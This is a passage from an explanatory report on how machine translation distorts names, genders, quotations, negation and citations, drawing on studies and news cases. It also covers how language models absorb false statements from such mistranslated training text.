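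NDTV reported Siddaramaiah's complaint that Facebook often shows translations by default and that authors cannot switch them off for their readers. His office added that many readers may not realize they are reading an automatic translation. Unlike Siddaramaiah, most people named in translated posts have no media adviser to write to Meta, and a false report of their death would not make the news.

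### Missing pronouns and wrong genders

Some languages leave out a subject that English normally requires. The Classical Chinese test set includes a saying by Zi Lu, 不仕無義, which has no stated subject. The English translator kept it general with "Not to take office is not righteous". Software that wrote "His refusal to take office is not righteous" would turn a principle into a criticism of a particular man.

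Gender causes a related problem because Estonian uses the same pronoun, *ta*, for "he" and "she". If the article about Oskala continued with *ta*, the translator would have to work out from her name or the rest of the article that she was a woman, and that *ta* meant her and not the treasurer.

Translation software sometimes gets gender wrong even when the source states it. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a medical exam question about a 14-year-old boy embarrassed by his breast growth. The French translation calls him *il* ("he") and then *cette patiente* ("this female patient"). The error changes the diagnosis, because breast growth is normal in a 14-year-old girl but is a medical finding in a boy.

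Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) measured gender errors in translation from English into Italian in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*. They used 3,888 sentences that identify a person only by occupation and reveal the person's gender through a pronoun. In Italian, the noun usually has to mark that gender. In two examples from September 2025, ChatGPT translated "housekeeper" as the feminine *la governante* although the pronoun was "he", and "farmer" as the masculine *il contadino* although the pronoun was "she".

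The main test used three related models with 7 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. Llama 2, a general-purpose model from 2023, chose the right gender for 80.8% of the men but only 23.3% of the women. TowerInstruct, a version of Llama 2 with further training for translation, was right for 72.9% of the men and 52.0% of the women. All the models did better when the person's gender matched the stereotype for the job.

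A model can score well on such a test by always choosing the stereotypical gender. So Manna and colleagues also scored pairs of sentences that differ only in "he" or "she", and counted a pair as correct only if the model got both sentences right. mBART, an older translation model, did best with 38.5% of pairs correct, compared with 36.7% for TowerInstruct and 13.1% for Llama 2.

These numbers may not apply to biographies, which the test did not include. A biography usually gives a first name and repeats the pronoun many times, so the software has more clues to the person's gender. It also has more chances to make a mistake, and a single "she" in a man's biography can make readers think the sentence is about his wife or sister.

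### Missing names and invented sentences

Translation software can also hallucinate whole sentences. *Shortcomings of LLMs for Low-Resource Translation* (2024) records a case from Quechua, an Indigenous language family of South America. GPT-3.5 translated a sentence meaning "you cooked the soup that your dad likes" into Spanish as a declaration of undying love.

The translation leaves out the father and the soup, and the speaker now confesses to feelings that nobody expressed. The Spanish contains no sign of the error. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and a current model would probably translate this sentence better, but the older output may still be online.

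If a sentence names two suspects and the translation drops one, the rest may still be true of the other. The result was worse in Meta's Instagram text, where the software dropped Siddaramaiah's name but kept his action and attributed it to someone else.

### A contest with deliberately hard names

SemEval-2025 Task 2 was a contest in translating English sentences with difficult names into ten languages, and 25 teams submitted final results. Its test collection, XC-Translate, pairs more than 50,000 sentences with human translations. About 11% of the named entities in the collection are people, and the others include artworks, books, films and places of worship.

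The organizers chose names that change a lot between languages. They kept a name only if the English form and its word-for-word translations shared less than half their characters with the usual names in French, German, Italian and Spanish. This rule excludes most living people, such as Angela Merkel, whose name is identical in all five languages. GPT-4 then wrote a short question about each selected person or thing, such as how long Mary of Burgundy was married to Emperor Maximilian I. Native speakers translated the questions and listed every acceptable form of the name.

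The contest scored names with a measure called M-ETA:

M-ETA = (1 ÷ N) × [I(e₁ ∈ E₁) + I(e₂ ∈ E₂) + … + I(e_N ∈ E_N)]

N is the number of names, eᵢ is the translated form of name i, and Eᵢ is the list of acceptable forms. I equals 1 if the form is on the list and 0 if it isn't, so M-ETA is the share of names the system got right. *Towards Cross-Cultural Machine Translation with Retrieval-Augmented Generation from Multilingual Knowledge Graphs* (2024), which introduced the measure, explains that in practice the scorer checks whether the translation contains one of the listed names. The scorer doesn't check what the sentence claims about the person.

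Some teams also used the correct entry in Wikidata, a free database that lists names in many languages, which amounts to being given the name. The other teams had to find the name themselves. The results below, from the contest report and SapienzaNLP's *Entity-Aware Machine Translation Leaderboard*, are averages over all ten languages. COMET is an automatic score for the quality of the whole translation.

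| System | Correct Wikidata entry supplied? | Names right (M-ETA, %) | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B with extra training | Yes | 89.1 | 94.7 |
| GPT-4o with Wikidata and example translations | Yes | 88.5 | 95.0 |
| SALT, which searches a name database | No | 77.1 | 91.8 |
| GPT-4o with instructions only | No | 46.7 | 91.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash with instructions only | No | 33.6 | 89.3 |

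Looking names up helps. GPT-4o got fewer than half of these names right without help, but nearly nine in ten when given the correct entry. According to Conia and colleagues, the remaining errors occurred mainly because some systems translated the name literally instead of using the one supplied, and others failed to fit the supplied name into the grammar of the sentence.

The table also shows that an overall quality score is a poor guide to how accurately a system translates names. SALT and the instructed GPT-4o have almost the same COMET score, but SALT got 77% of the names right and GPT-4o got 47%.

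The contest report has no separate result for people, but one team published its own for English to Korean. Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models in *Team ACK at SemEval-2025 Task 2*. The average score on people's names was 27%, which includes a small DeepSeek model that got almost none right. GPT-4o got 39%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the highest score, 46%.

Across all types of names, GPT-4o's score rose with fame, from 36% for names with the fewest Wikipedia page views to 51% for those with the most. Even the least popular subjects had Wikipedia pages, so someone like Oskala would be more obscure than anyone in the test.

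GPT-4o scored 39%, but some of the other 61% may be recognizable spellings that weren't on the list, rather than cases where it confused the person with someone else. Some failures had little to do with names. Two bilingual annotators examined 650 outputs from the 13 models and found 266 with a wrong name and 308 with an "incorrect response", such as an answer to the question instead of a translation, and an answer may not contain the name at all.

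### Court judgments with easier names

*Towards English–Mizo Legal Machine Translation* (Singh, Boyshana and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower error rate. Mizo has about 830,000 speakers, most of them in northeast India, and uses the Latin alphabet. The researchers further trained NLLB-200, an open translation model, on 11,522 sentence pairs from Indian court judgments and tested it on 1,000 others.

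They then looked at the 842 places where the human translator had copied a name or other fixed item without changing it. The model copied 814 of them correctly (96.7%), corrupted 15 (1.8%) and omitted 13 (1.5%). These items include people, places, case numbers and dates. The corrupted examples they describe involve institutions, laws and similar wording, such as "District Councils" losing its plural "s". They give no separate count for people, so the error rate for people's names could be higher or lower than the overall 3.3%.

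The two studies selected nearly opposite kinds of names. XC-Translate excludes names that look the same in several languages, and the Mizo count includes only items that a translator had copied exactly. The Mizo model also had the advantage of training on similar judgments, and it never had to change scripts, whereas a translator into Korean has to write each foreign name in Korean letters.

Therefore, neither figure is the error rate for names on the web. An ordinary news story in a European language mostly contains names that the software only has to copy, so the Mizo result is probably the closer guide for good software. Old or weak software can fail even at copying. In *Do Not Change Me*, Wisniewski, Pokrywka and Rostek (2025) tested copying with items such as social media handles, which translators should never alter. EuroLLM preserved 96% of the handles, Google Translate 88%, and the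 small open OPUS models only 35%. One wrong character in a handle can point to another person's account.

Counting correct names also doesn't show whether the translation changed what the sentence says about the person. In 5 of 230 passages with legal terms, the Mizo model used a word that changed the meaning. In one case it translated "accused" as *pawikhawihtu*, which means "troublemaker". If that sentence had included the defendant's name, the name could still have been counted as perfectly copied.

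### Why a low error rate still matters

If a training set contained 100 million names from machine-translated pages and the Mizo rates applied, about 1.8 million names would be corrupted and another 1.5 million would be missing. The real rates are unknown, but even at a tenth of these rates, more than 300,000 names would be corrupted or missing.

Software is also more likely to get a name wrong somewhere in a long article. If each name has a 96.7% chance of being translated correctly and the errors are independent, an article with 20 names has only about a 51% chance of getting them all right. In practice, errors cluster, because software that garbles a name once will often garble it again. Fewer articles therefore contain a mistake than this calculation implies, but those that do may repeat it throughout.

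The effect of a mistranslation on a person depends on how much else is available about them. Thousands of English pages give Xi Jinping's name correctly, far outnumbering a few bad translations. But if the only English page about Oskala is a mistranslation, every English sentence about her may be wrong.

Automatic quality scores are a poor safeguard. Kim, Park and Kim (2026) tested them in *REBEAL* by altering the human reference translations the scores rely on. In one example, they changed "Vicente Siso's painting" to "Pablo Picasso's painting". The translation under test stayed the same, so its score should have fallen when the reference named the wrong painter. With the smallest changes, typically a single name, the score instead rose in 38% of passages for XCOMET and 30% for MetricX, two leading metrics. Human judges shown both references almost always preferred the original, though that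 check also covered other kinds of damage.

Human translations contain name errors too. In three sets of professional reference translations, names accounted for 2.6% to 14.7% of the errors annotators marked.

Kim and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B a source sentence together with a damaged reference translation. When the damage was a swapped name, the model's output changed by only 1.4 points on a scale of how much editing a text needs, compared with 23 to 25 points for other kinds of damage. The model apparently took the name from the source and ignored the wrong one. *Incentivizing Parametric Knowledge via Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that rewarding models for correct names on about 7,000 XC-Translate examples also improved their general translations.

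## How does machine translation change quotes and citations?

A translation can misrepresent someone by changing what they said, even if it names the right person and correctly identifies everyone's role. Readers take the words inside quotation marks to be the speaker's own. That can't be strictly true of a translated quotation, but readers accept it because they assume a competent translator chose the words. Translation software copies the quotation marks, so a badly translated quotation looks as exact as a good one.

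By 2018 some newsrooms were quoting raw machine translations. According to Slator, Business Insider printed Google's translation of a statement that China's commerce ministry issued in July of that year, during a trade dispute with the United States, as a direct quotation. In the quotation, the Chinese side "promised not to fight the first shot" but "had to be forced" to strike back, and the ministry appeared to refer to its own side as "they". The software may have added "they", since Chinese often omits the subject. Reuters, apparently using a human translator, had China promising not to *fire* the first shot. The Washington Post, Breitbart and the Straits Times also printed the "first shot" mistake but changed the later phrase to "we are forced", which made the English more natural but did not make the whole quotation accurate.

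The Business Insider story also quoted the ministry as saying that consumers "will also harm the interests of American businesses and people". The ministry presumably meant that the tariffs would. Business Insider removed the machine-translated passages about an hour after Slator's article appeared.

### How "deter" became "curb"

In June 2016 the Estonian newspaper *Postimees* published an interview with Michael McFaul, a former US ambassador to Russia. Maria Zakharova, spokesperson for Russia's foreign ministry, then wrote on her blog that one of his remarks had caused an uproar on the Russian internet. In the Russian version, McFaul said that the United States should *obuzdat* Russia, a verb that means to bridle a horse and suggests breaking a spirited animal.

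Berdy (2016), in *Lies, Damn Lies and Translation*, tried to find out what McFaul had actually said. English-language sites had translated the Russian version of his words back into English as "curb", "rein in" and "restrain". UAWire, in *McFaul: Russia needs to be 'curbed'*, credited the Russian outlet RBC and printed this as a direct quotation: "The United States should curb Russia according to need and respond to it". The closest match Berdy found in the English edition of *Postimees* was "Tragically again, NATO has to deter Russian threats." McFaul said he didn't understand where the other version had come from.

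The translation back into English was accurate, so the mistake happened earlier. Berdy, a professional translator, first thought "curb" was a poor choice, but a dictionary showed her that the word originally meant a strap used to restrain a horse. She guesses that McFaul spoke English, that *Postimees* translated him into Estonian and that Russian media translated the Estonian. She doesn't read Estonian, so she could not check the Estonian version.

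Berdy concludes that Russian internet users were outraged by a quote they had made up. But the Russian reports contain both the "curb" remark and a separate remark about NATO and Russian threats, so the "curb" remark may instead have come from a different sentence in the Estonian interview. There is no evidence that software produced the Russian version.

Machine translation probably played a part when McFaul's words were translated back into English. Berdy thinks one blogger must have used it, because the blogger's version has McFaul saying that Russia must "curb", as if Russia were to do the curbing. A blog's English copy of RIA Novosti's *The US should “rein in Russia”* (2016) also reads like raw machine output. It quotes McFaul as saying that the US should act "in accordance with the needs of curb Russian", and that NATO had to "reflect posed by Moscow's threat". A common Russian verb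 means both "reflect" and "repel", which would explain the second phrase.

LB.ua's *Former US envoy says Russia must be restrained* (2016) reports the same doubtful remark without quotation marks. It still attributes the opinion to McFaul but doesn't present the English words as his.

Human translators can also distort quotes. In 1996 the Hungarian newspaper *Blikk* translated Madonna's interview answers into Hungarian, and *USA Today* had them translated back into English, according to Language Log's *Colorless milk ports flap furiously*. The result was so odd that the cartoonist Garry Trudeau exaggerated it in a parody for *Time*. Lines he made up, such as "I am a tip-top starlet", have since circulated as real quotes from Madonna.

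### Noam Chomsky and the "milk port"

In August 2013 the Turkish daily *Yeni Şafak* published a front-page interview with the linguist Noam Chomsky, which it said had taken place in English by email. Chomsky had answered some questions by email, and he published that exchange to show how much the newspaper had changed it. Hürriyet Daily News' *Chomsky accuses Turkish daily of fabricating parts of interview* compared the two versions. On Turkish policy in Syria and Egypt, Chomsky had written that "more nuanced approaches are appropriate". The newspaper quoted him as saying that Turkey had "stood with the oppressed people". Some of the printed questions and answers did not appear in his emails.

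*Yeni Şafak* then admitted that it had invented three sentences. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish daily admits to making up parts of Chomsky interview*, it maintained that the rest was genuine and came partly from a second email that Chomsky had forgotten, and it published the supposed English text of that email. Chomsky had already said that he "did not answer any additional questions", according to iMediaEthics' *Turkish Newspaper Yeni Safak Faked at least 3 Noam Chomsky Quotes*.

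The English text made the newspaper's position worse because one of Chomsky's supposed answers contained the words "when everything that milk port, enters the work order". Turkish readers recognized *süt liman*, an idiom for calm made up of the words for "milk" and "port".

Language Log put the printed Turkish sentence into Google Translate and got the "milk port" sentence word for word. This is strong evidence that someone translated the English from the Turkish, although *Yeni Şafak* had said that the English came first. The sentence before it describes Western states as "flapping" because of the chaos in the Middle East. Google Translate did not recognize the Turkish verb there, which is about causing alarm, so Language Log concluded that a person had also edited the English.

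Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish daily apologizes for fabricated Chomsky interview* reported that *Yeni Şafak* withdrew the interview and apologized for "mistakes", and that the reporter, Burcu Bulut, admitted adding to Chomsky's words. Neither apology, as reported there, mentions translation software.

A person invented the false quotations in Turkish, so machine translation did not cause them, but it helped to produce a fake English original. The bad English exposed the fake in 2013. A current system would probably translate the idiom into plausible English, giving readers much less reason to suspect a translation.

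The affair also left several English versions of the same invented sentence online. Hürriyet Daily News, for example, translated the "milk port" passage as "when everything goes well, then the West becomes alarmed". A crawler could collect both this version and the "milk port" one, each in quotation marks next to Chomsky's name.

### When "not" or "reportedly" disappears

When machine translation drops a small word such as "not" from a quotation, the sentence often still reads naturally but means the opposite. This makes the error harder to notice than a mistranslation that looks odd.

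*It's not a Non-Issue* (Hossain, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) collects negation errors from systems entered in the 2018 and 2019 WMT translation contests. In a Lithuanian court story, the lawyer for a dead motorcyclist's family asks for "reversal of the verdict of not guilty". In the machine translation, the lawyer "asks for the conviction to be lifted". The court had acquitted the defendant, but an English reader would think the defendant had been convicted and that the victim's family wanted the conviction overturned. In another example, a Turkish warning against running for office became "if you can't take criticism from voters, you're a candidate for state duty".

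Hossain and colleagues also compared human ratings of sentences with and without negation. The best Lithuanian-to-English system of 2019 averaged 0.093 on sentences with negation and 0.262 on those without. The ratings are standardized, so the gap is about a sixth of a standard deviation of a rater's scores. The researchers report some differences as percentages, which makes them look larger. Their biggest drop, 68.9% for Turkish to English, is a fall from 0.045 for all sentences to 0.014 for those with negation. Negated sentences scored higher in translations from Finnish, Kazakh and Chinese into English. The examples are therefore more informative than the averages, which also depend on everything else in a sentence.

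Current models handle a simple "not" well. In *“Not” is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) tested six open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on 100 short negative sentences from each of four languages. Each model kept the negation in at least 96 of the 100 sentences from English, French and Vietnamese, and in 89 to 97 of those from Chinese. The Chinese figures understate the models' accuracy because the automatic check rejected translations such as "unclear" for "not clear". The researchers inspected apparent failures from a separate set of Chinese sentences and found that about nine in ten were of this harmless kind. The models also did well on longer sentences adapted from a standard test set, though they made slightly more errors when the sentence was negative.

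These tests cover only the simplest kind of negation. The short English sentences all use "not", and the French ones exclude words for "never" and "nobody". The tests would also have excluded the Lithuanian story, because its word for an acquittal contains no separate "not", so a translator can preserve every "not" and still confuse "acquitted" with "convicted".

Hearsay is harder to preserve in translation when one language marks it with a verb ending, as Estonian does, and the other needs extra words. Suppose a later article about the accountant Maret Oskala said *Laekur olevat klubi raha varastanud*, "The treasurer is said to have stolen the club's money." The verb form *olevat* marks the claim as hearsay. If the software produces "The treasurer stole the club's money", it presents an allegation as fact, even though it translates the treasurer's role and the alleged crime correctly.

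German newspapers use a special verb form to report what someone said, sometimes for several sentences in a row. After quoting a prosecutor, a reporter can write *Er habe das Geld genommen*, which means that, according to the prosecutor, he took the money. A translation that says only "He took the money" makes the accusation sound like the reporter's own, even though no names have changed.

Neither Hossain and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues measured how often software loses these markers. Language models can lose them even when they aren't translating. In tests described in *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), two memory systems for AI assistants stored the note "Alice is reportedly an admin" as a definite statement that she was an admin.

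A translation can also lose an accusation that the speaker only implied. The scoring guide for *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, gives the example of a speaker who says "I'm not saying he lied, but the figures he presented don't quite match" the source documents. A translation that reads "I'm not saying he lied; the figures just don't match" gets three points out of five. It keeps the denial but loses the hint that he lied.

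### Checking a quote by translating it back

An editor who can't read the original language might check a quotation by translating it back and comparing the result with the source, but the evidence for this method is mixed. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on errors in farm machinery manuals, reviews earlier studies of it. In one, a bad translation of "tit for tat" came back as perfect English. This can happen with a literal translation because the software reverses its own mistake when translating back.

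In a study of 52 people using machine translation, seeing the text translated back into the original language made them more confident but did not improve their translations. The method did better in a study with physicians, where it caught a critical error in a medication instruction more often than an automatic quality estimate did. Scores based on this round trip are better at ranking whole translation systems than at judging individual sentences, which limits their use to an editor checking a quotation of a sentence or two.

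In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) are more optimistic about using round-trip translation to find errors. They argue that when a text's meaning changes after translation into another language and back, the outward translation was usually bad, and that newer systems are less prone to the copying that once hid such errors. They translated 200 English texts through eight sequences of languages and back into English. Leading open models scored above 88 for languages with plenty of training text, on a quality scale where scores above 80 generally indicate a faithful translation. They scored below 50 for languages with little training text, where they invented content, omitted content or drifted from the original meaning.

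These results are consistent if editors treat a changed quotation as a good reason to find someone who reads both languages, and an unchanged one as weak evidence that the translation is right. The check can't show whether the person ever said the words.

### Wikipedia footnotes that led to the wrong page

A footnote lets readers check a claim, provided the cited page supports it. Translation can separate a footnote from the claim it supports. For instance, if software merges or reorders two sentences, the footnote may end up next to a claim that its source doesn't make.

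In March 2026, 404 Media reported AI errors in the work of paid Wikipedia translators working for a nonprofit, the Open Knowledge Association (OKA). One draft, about the French La Bourdonnaye family, cited a specific page of a book for the family's origins, but the Wikipedia editor Ilyas Lebleu looked up the page and found that it didn't mention the family. Lebleu checked the first few translations on a list and found swapped sources and unsourced sentences. An article on the 1879 French Senate election had paragraphs based on unrelated material.

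Lebleu chose the first few articles on the list to avoid picking only bad examples. That makes the check fairer, but it doesn't give an error rate, because the report includes neither the number of articles checked nor the number with errors.

The editors decided against banning OKA's translations. Under their rule, an OKA translator who receives four correct warnings within six months for text that its sources don't support will be blocked after one more case. Other editors may then delete that translator's work unless someone in good standing takes responsibility for it. A separate Wikipedia policy from the same month forbids using language models to write or rewrite articles but allows some translations if a person skilled in both languages reviews them, according to Library Learning Space (2026).

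OKA's founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, told 404 Media that errors occur but that translators must check their text against the cited sources. He said that OKA pays by the hour and sets no fixed quota. An OKA job posting, however, offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week and expected 5 to 20 articles a week. At 20 articles, a full-time translator would have two hours for each, including time to find and read its sources.

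Zimmermann (2026) gave a fuller account in *Ten thousand translated articles*, on Diff, the Wikimedia movement's blog. OKA studied 119 of its articles in ten language pairs and recorded what translators corrected before publication. The translators changed 27% of the AI-generated text. About three-quarters of the corrections fixed problems the AI had introduced, and the rest fixed weaknesses in the original article. Between 5% and 6% of the errors changed the meaning.

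The study shows that review is necessary, but it counts only the errors that translators noticed. Zimmermann also writes that editors flagged serious problems in "well under 1%" of OKA's 10,000 articles. That figure, too, includes only the problems people noticed, and a false footnote can go unnoticed until somebody looks up the source.

Zimmermann disputes that translation caused the worst case. He writes that a translator added material that was not in the original article, including a citation to an unrelated page, and that the AI draft made the bad addition easier to miss. He doesn't name the article, though the description resembles the La Bourdonnaye draft. In such a case, comparing the two language versions would show whether the faulty footnote was already in the original. If it wasn't, only the saved AI draft can show whether the software or the translator introduced it.

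OKA's main new safeguard is a second language model that compares the finished translation with the original article. Zimmermann told 404 Media that early results were "highly effective" but gave no figures, and he acknowledged that the check is unreliable without human review. It should be able to catch an added paragraph or a swapped footnote, but it won't catch a bad citation already in the original. OKA's other new rule addresses that problem by requiring translators to check for themselves that a sentence's sources support it before they translate it.

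### Invented quotes with no translation involved

Language models also invent quotations, and to a reader the result can look much like a mistranslation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, collected several examples involving its own staff. In June 2025 the news site WinBuzzer quoted EFF's Corynne McSherry and linked to an article she had never written. WinBuzzer's editor, who wrote the story and reused the quote in two later ones, admitted that it was false and blamed the AI tools he used for research and citations. The *Arabian Post* quoted a "Linh Nguyen" of EFF, but nobody at EFF remembers a colleague by that name.

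EFF's account does not mention translation, and nothing in these cases suggests it. There was no original statement for software to distort.

Translation might seem a more likely explanation in the case of Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor of the Dutch newspaper *NRC*, who wrote about a special issue of the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR). CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) reports that he attributed made-up quotations to eight people. The Dutch freelancer Menno van den Bos found AI-generated or otherwise fabricated quotes in 15 of Vandermeersch's 53 Substack posts. Vandermeersch's employer, the publisher Mediahuis, suspended him.

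Vandermeersch said he had worked from AI summaries of reports and had wrongly presented their contents as people's own words. He did not mention translation in the statement that CJR quotes. CJR found that none of the eight people appeared in the project he was writing about, and van den Bos could not find the quotations anywhere else. A mistranslated quotation would normally have an original that could be found, even if its meaning was quite different, so invention is the better explanation.

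## What does a language model learn from false statements in its training text?

Pretraining only teaches a model to predict the next token, so the model learns false statements in the same way as true ones. Whether it later repeats a false statement in an answer depends largely on how often the correct version appears in the training text and on how many different wordings each version has.

### How a model stores a fact about a person

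Suppose a model has to continue the words "Maret Oskala works as an". *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) summarizes what earlier studies found about this kind of recall. Attention in the model's first layer combines the pieces of the name at the name's last token. Later layers then work like a lookup table, with the name as the key and whatever the model has learned about that person as the entry. A final attention layer extracts the part that the sentence calls for, here the job, and the model writes "accountant".

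To study how language models learn facts about people, Zucchet and colleagues trained small models on biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer, and no attribute could be worked out from the others. When they tested a model on a person, they used sentence patterns it had not seen for that person, so it could not succeed by reciting a training sentence.

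The models learned in three phases. They very quickly picked up general statistics, such as which employers are common. They then reached a long plateau, where they did no better than a model with these statistics but no information about any individual. They began to connect particular people with particular facts only after this plateau. Its length grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data.

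During the plateau, the models were learning to use the name when predicting the fact. To test this, the researchers restarted training with attention patterns copied from a model that had already passed the plateau, and the plateau disappeared.

The models began giving confident wrong answers about people who were not in the training data at the same time as they learned facts about people who were, though they were less confident about the people who were not.

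When Zucchet and colleagues continued training pretrained models on biographies of new people, the models' knowledge of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before they had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies only partly prevented this. The experiment added people rather than correcting errors, but it suggests that training a pretrained model on a correct biography of Oskala could damage its knowledge of other people.

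### What a model does with two versions

Suppose 50 English pages give the birthplace of a famous singer. Forty correctly give Lisbon, and ten give Porto because of a translation error. Oskala, the accountant in the invented example, appears on only four English pages. One correctly reports that she went to the police about the treasurer. The other three are translations of the same Estonian article, and all wrongly identify her as the suspect.

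If r is the share of pages with the correct version and q is the probability that the model gives to that version, the average penalty in training is

L(q) = −[r × ln q + (1 − r) × ln(1 − q)]

The penalty is smallest when q equals r. A model that matched its training data exactly would therefore give these probabilities:

| Person | Correct statements | False statements | Probability of the correct version | Probability of the false version |
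|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous singer | 40 | 10 | 80% | 20% |
| Maret Oskala | 1 | 3 | 25% | 75% |

The answer a user sees also depends on how the chatbot picks its words. If it draws answers at random according to these probabilities, it is wrong about the singer one time in five and about Oskala three times in four. If it always picks the most probable answer, it is right about the singer and wrong about Oskala every time.

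This idealized example assumes that the model has room to store both versions, that every page counts equally, that no pages are filtered out, and that nothing else in the training data bears on the question. If the three false pages were identical, a builder who removes duplicates might delete two of them, leaving one page for each version and a probability of 50%. Three translations with different wordings would probably all be kept. If only four pages mention a fact, the model may not learn either version.

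### Scattered errors and consistent errors

Models don't always match the frequencies in their data. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared with both a correct and an incorrect solution. In one version of the experiment, each wrong solution contained a random mistake. In another, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

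Krestnikov measured the probability the model gave to the correct solution as a share of the total probability it gave to that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have written. A model that only matched frequencies would score 50%. With scattered errors, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, so it somewhat favored correct solutions. With consistent errors it scored 48.8%, close to no preference. In a related experiment, larger models, with up to 3.08 billion parameters, scored about 55% to 57% with scattered errors and 49% to 51% with consistent ones.

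The advantage persisted when scattered errors outnumbered correct solutions. These are results for models with 86 million parameters:

| Wrong solutions for each correct one | Share for the correct solution if the model matched frequencies | Share the model gave it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% |

Consistent errors were more damaging when they were in the majority. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model ranked the false solution above the correct one in 72% of comparisons. At 80%, it did so in 90%. But models did favor the correct solution when a false rule changed only the first multiplication in a calculation, ranking it higher in 55.6% of comparisons at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov cannot fully explain this exception.

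Many earlier experiments used a more lenient test, measuring only whether the model ranks the correct answer above one particular wrong answer. Suppose ten false pages about the singer give ten different cities. Each false city gets only 2% of the probability, so Lisbon easily ranks above any one of them even if the model has no preference for the truth. By this measure, Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter model was right 87.4% of the time when the errors were scattered, which makes its preference for correct solutions look much larger than it was.

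Tests on mathematics may also overstate how well models would filter errors in biographies. A model can learn the rules of arithmetic from many problems and use them to predict the correct solution to another, but no general rule would let it predict where a singer was born or whether Oskala was the accuser or the accused. Models could therefore favor the correct version less for facts about people, or not at all.

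Krestnikov's test on Wikipedia text is closer to this subject. It used 20,000 paragraphs and replaced names consistently, for example changing every "France" to "Japan". After training on equal amounts of original and altered text, the models favored the original version of a new paragraph in 46% to 49% of cases, which is about chance. A consistent false name was apparently as easy to learn as the real one. Krestnikov tested names of all kinds and did not report a usable separate result for people.

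Translation can produce both consistent and scattered errors. A program makes a consistent error when it always turns one surname into the same wrong surname, or mishandles the same grammatical construction every time. When several programs garble a name in different ways, the errors are scattered and may partly cancel out.

A text's style may also affect what a model learns from it. According to Krestnikov, *Formality is Favored* (2024) found that models trained on conflicting statements tend to follow the more formal and better-written version. If this holds for translations, a fluent mistranslation of a news report could influence a model more than a correct but clumsy forum post.

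### How many documents a fact needs

The worked example assumes that the model learns what is on four pages, which may be too few for real models. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how a model's accuracy depends on the number of relevant training documents. They took trivia questions, such as where the poet Dante was born, and used a program to identify the people, places and things named in large training sets. They counted a document as relevant if it named both the subject of the question and the correct answer, such as Dante and Florence.

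BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when its training text contained around ten relevant documents. With around 10,000, it answered more than 55% correctly. The pattern held for other model families and for a second set of questions.

People who had the background text in front of them were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the pattern for models. This suggests that models don't do worse on rare facts simply because those questions are harder.

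To test cause and effect, the researchers then trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, and a second one on C4 without any of the relevant documents for a sample of questions. The deletions removed about 30% of C4. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did poorly on questions that had few, so deleting those documents made little difference.

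The document counts are rough. The researchers read 300 of the documents counted as relevant and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained some useful information, and the rest were irrelevant. Counting all documents that mentioned the subject worked worse. For facts with fewer than five relevant documents, the number of mentions did not predict accuracy. A model can therefore be no more accurate about a famous person's obscure facts, such as a minor court case, than it is about Oskala.

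The study counted a document as relevant only if it contained the correct answer, so it measured how much correct text a model needs but didn't test what happens when wrong text competes with it. If BLOOM-176B still gets three out of four questions wrong after training on ten documents containing each answer, a single mistranslated page probably won't reliably teach it a false fact either. Its wrong answers about little-known people may more often be guesses than claims it learned from a mistranslated page.

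Knowledge of rare facts improved only slowly as models grew. Extending the trend, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters, more than 5,000 times as many as BLOOM-176B, to do well on rare facts. That forecast is based on models from 2022 and earlier, and today's models learn more because they train longer on better data. Rare facts remain a problem, however. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) survey how training loses or distorts rare knowledge, and they argue that common evaluation methods hide such failures.

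### Repetition in different words

A model can memorize a sentence without being able to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in *Physics of Language Models* with biographies of 100,000 invented people. They pretrained a model on all the biographies, trained it to answer questions about half of the people, and tested it on the other half.

When each person had a single biography, the model could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Most of its correct answers were birth dates, which always came right after the name. When each person had five biographies with different wordings and sentence orders, accuracy rose to 96.6%. Five wordings with the sentences in the same order gave 41%, and one wording with its sentences in five different orders gave 70%.

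The researchers also found that a model trained on one biography per person mostly didn't attach the employer to the name. It relied on the sentences between them, as if it had learned that whoever was born on a certain date and studied at a certain university works at a certain company. A question that contains only the name gives such a model too little information to recall the employer. A model trained on varied biographies attached all six facts to the name itself.

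Translation can supply varied wording. Allen-Zhu and Li mention in a footnote that adding French translations of the English biographies raised accuracy to about 40%. Those translations repeated correct facts, but the method doesn't depend on the facts being correct, so translated copies of an error could presumably have the same effect. Three differently worded English versions of the false report about Oskala may therefore do more harm than three identical ones. After training on a single false sentence, a model might complete it from its opening words but still not repeat the accusation when asked who Oskala is.

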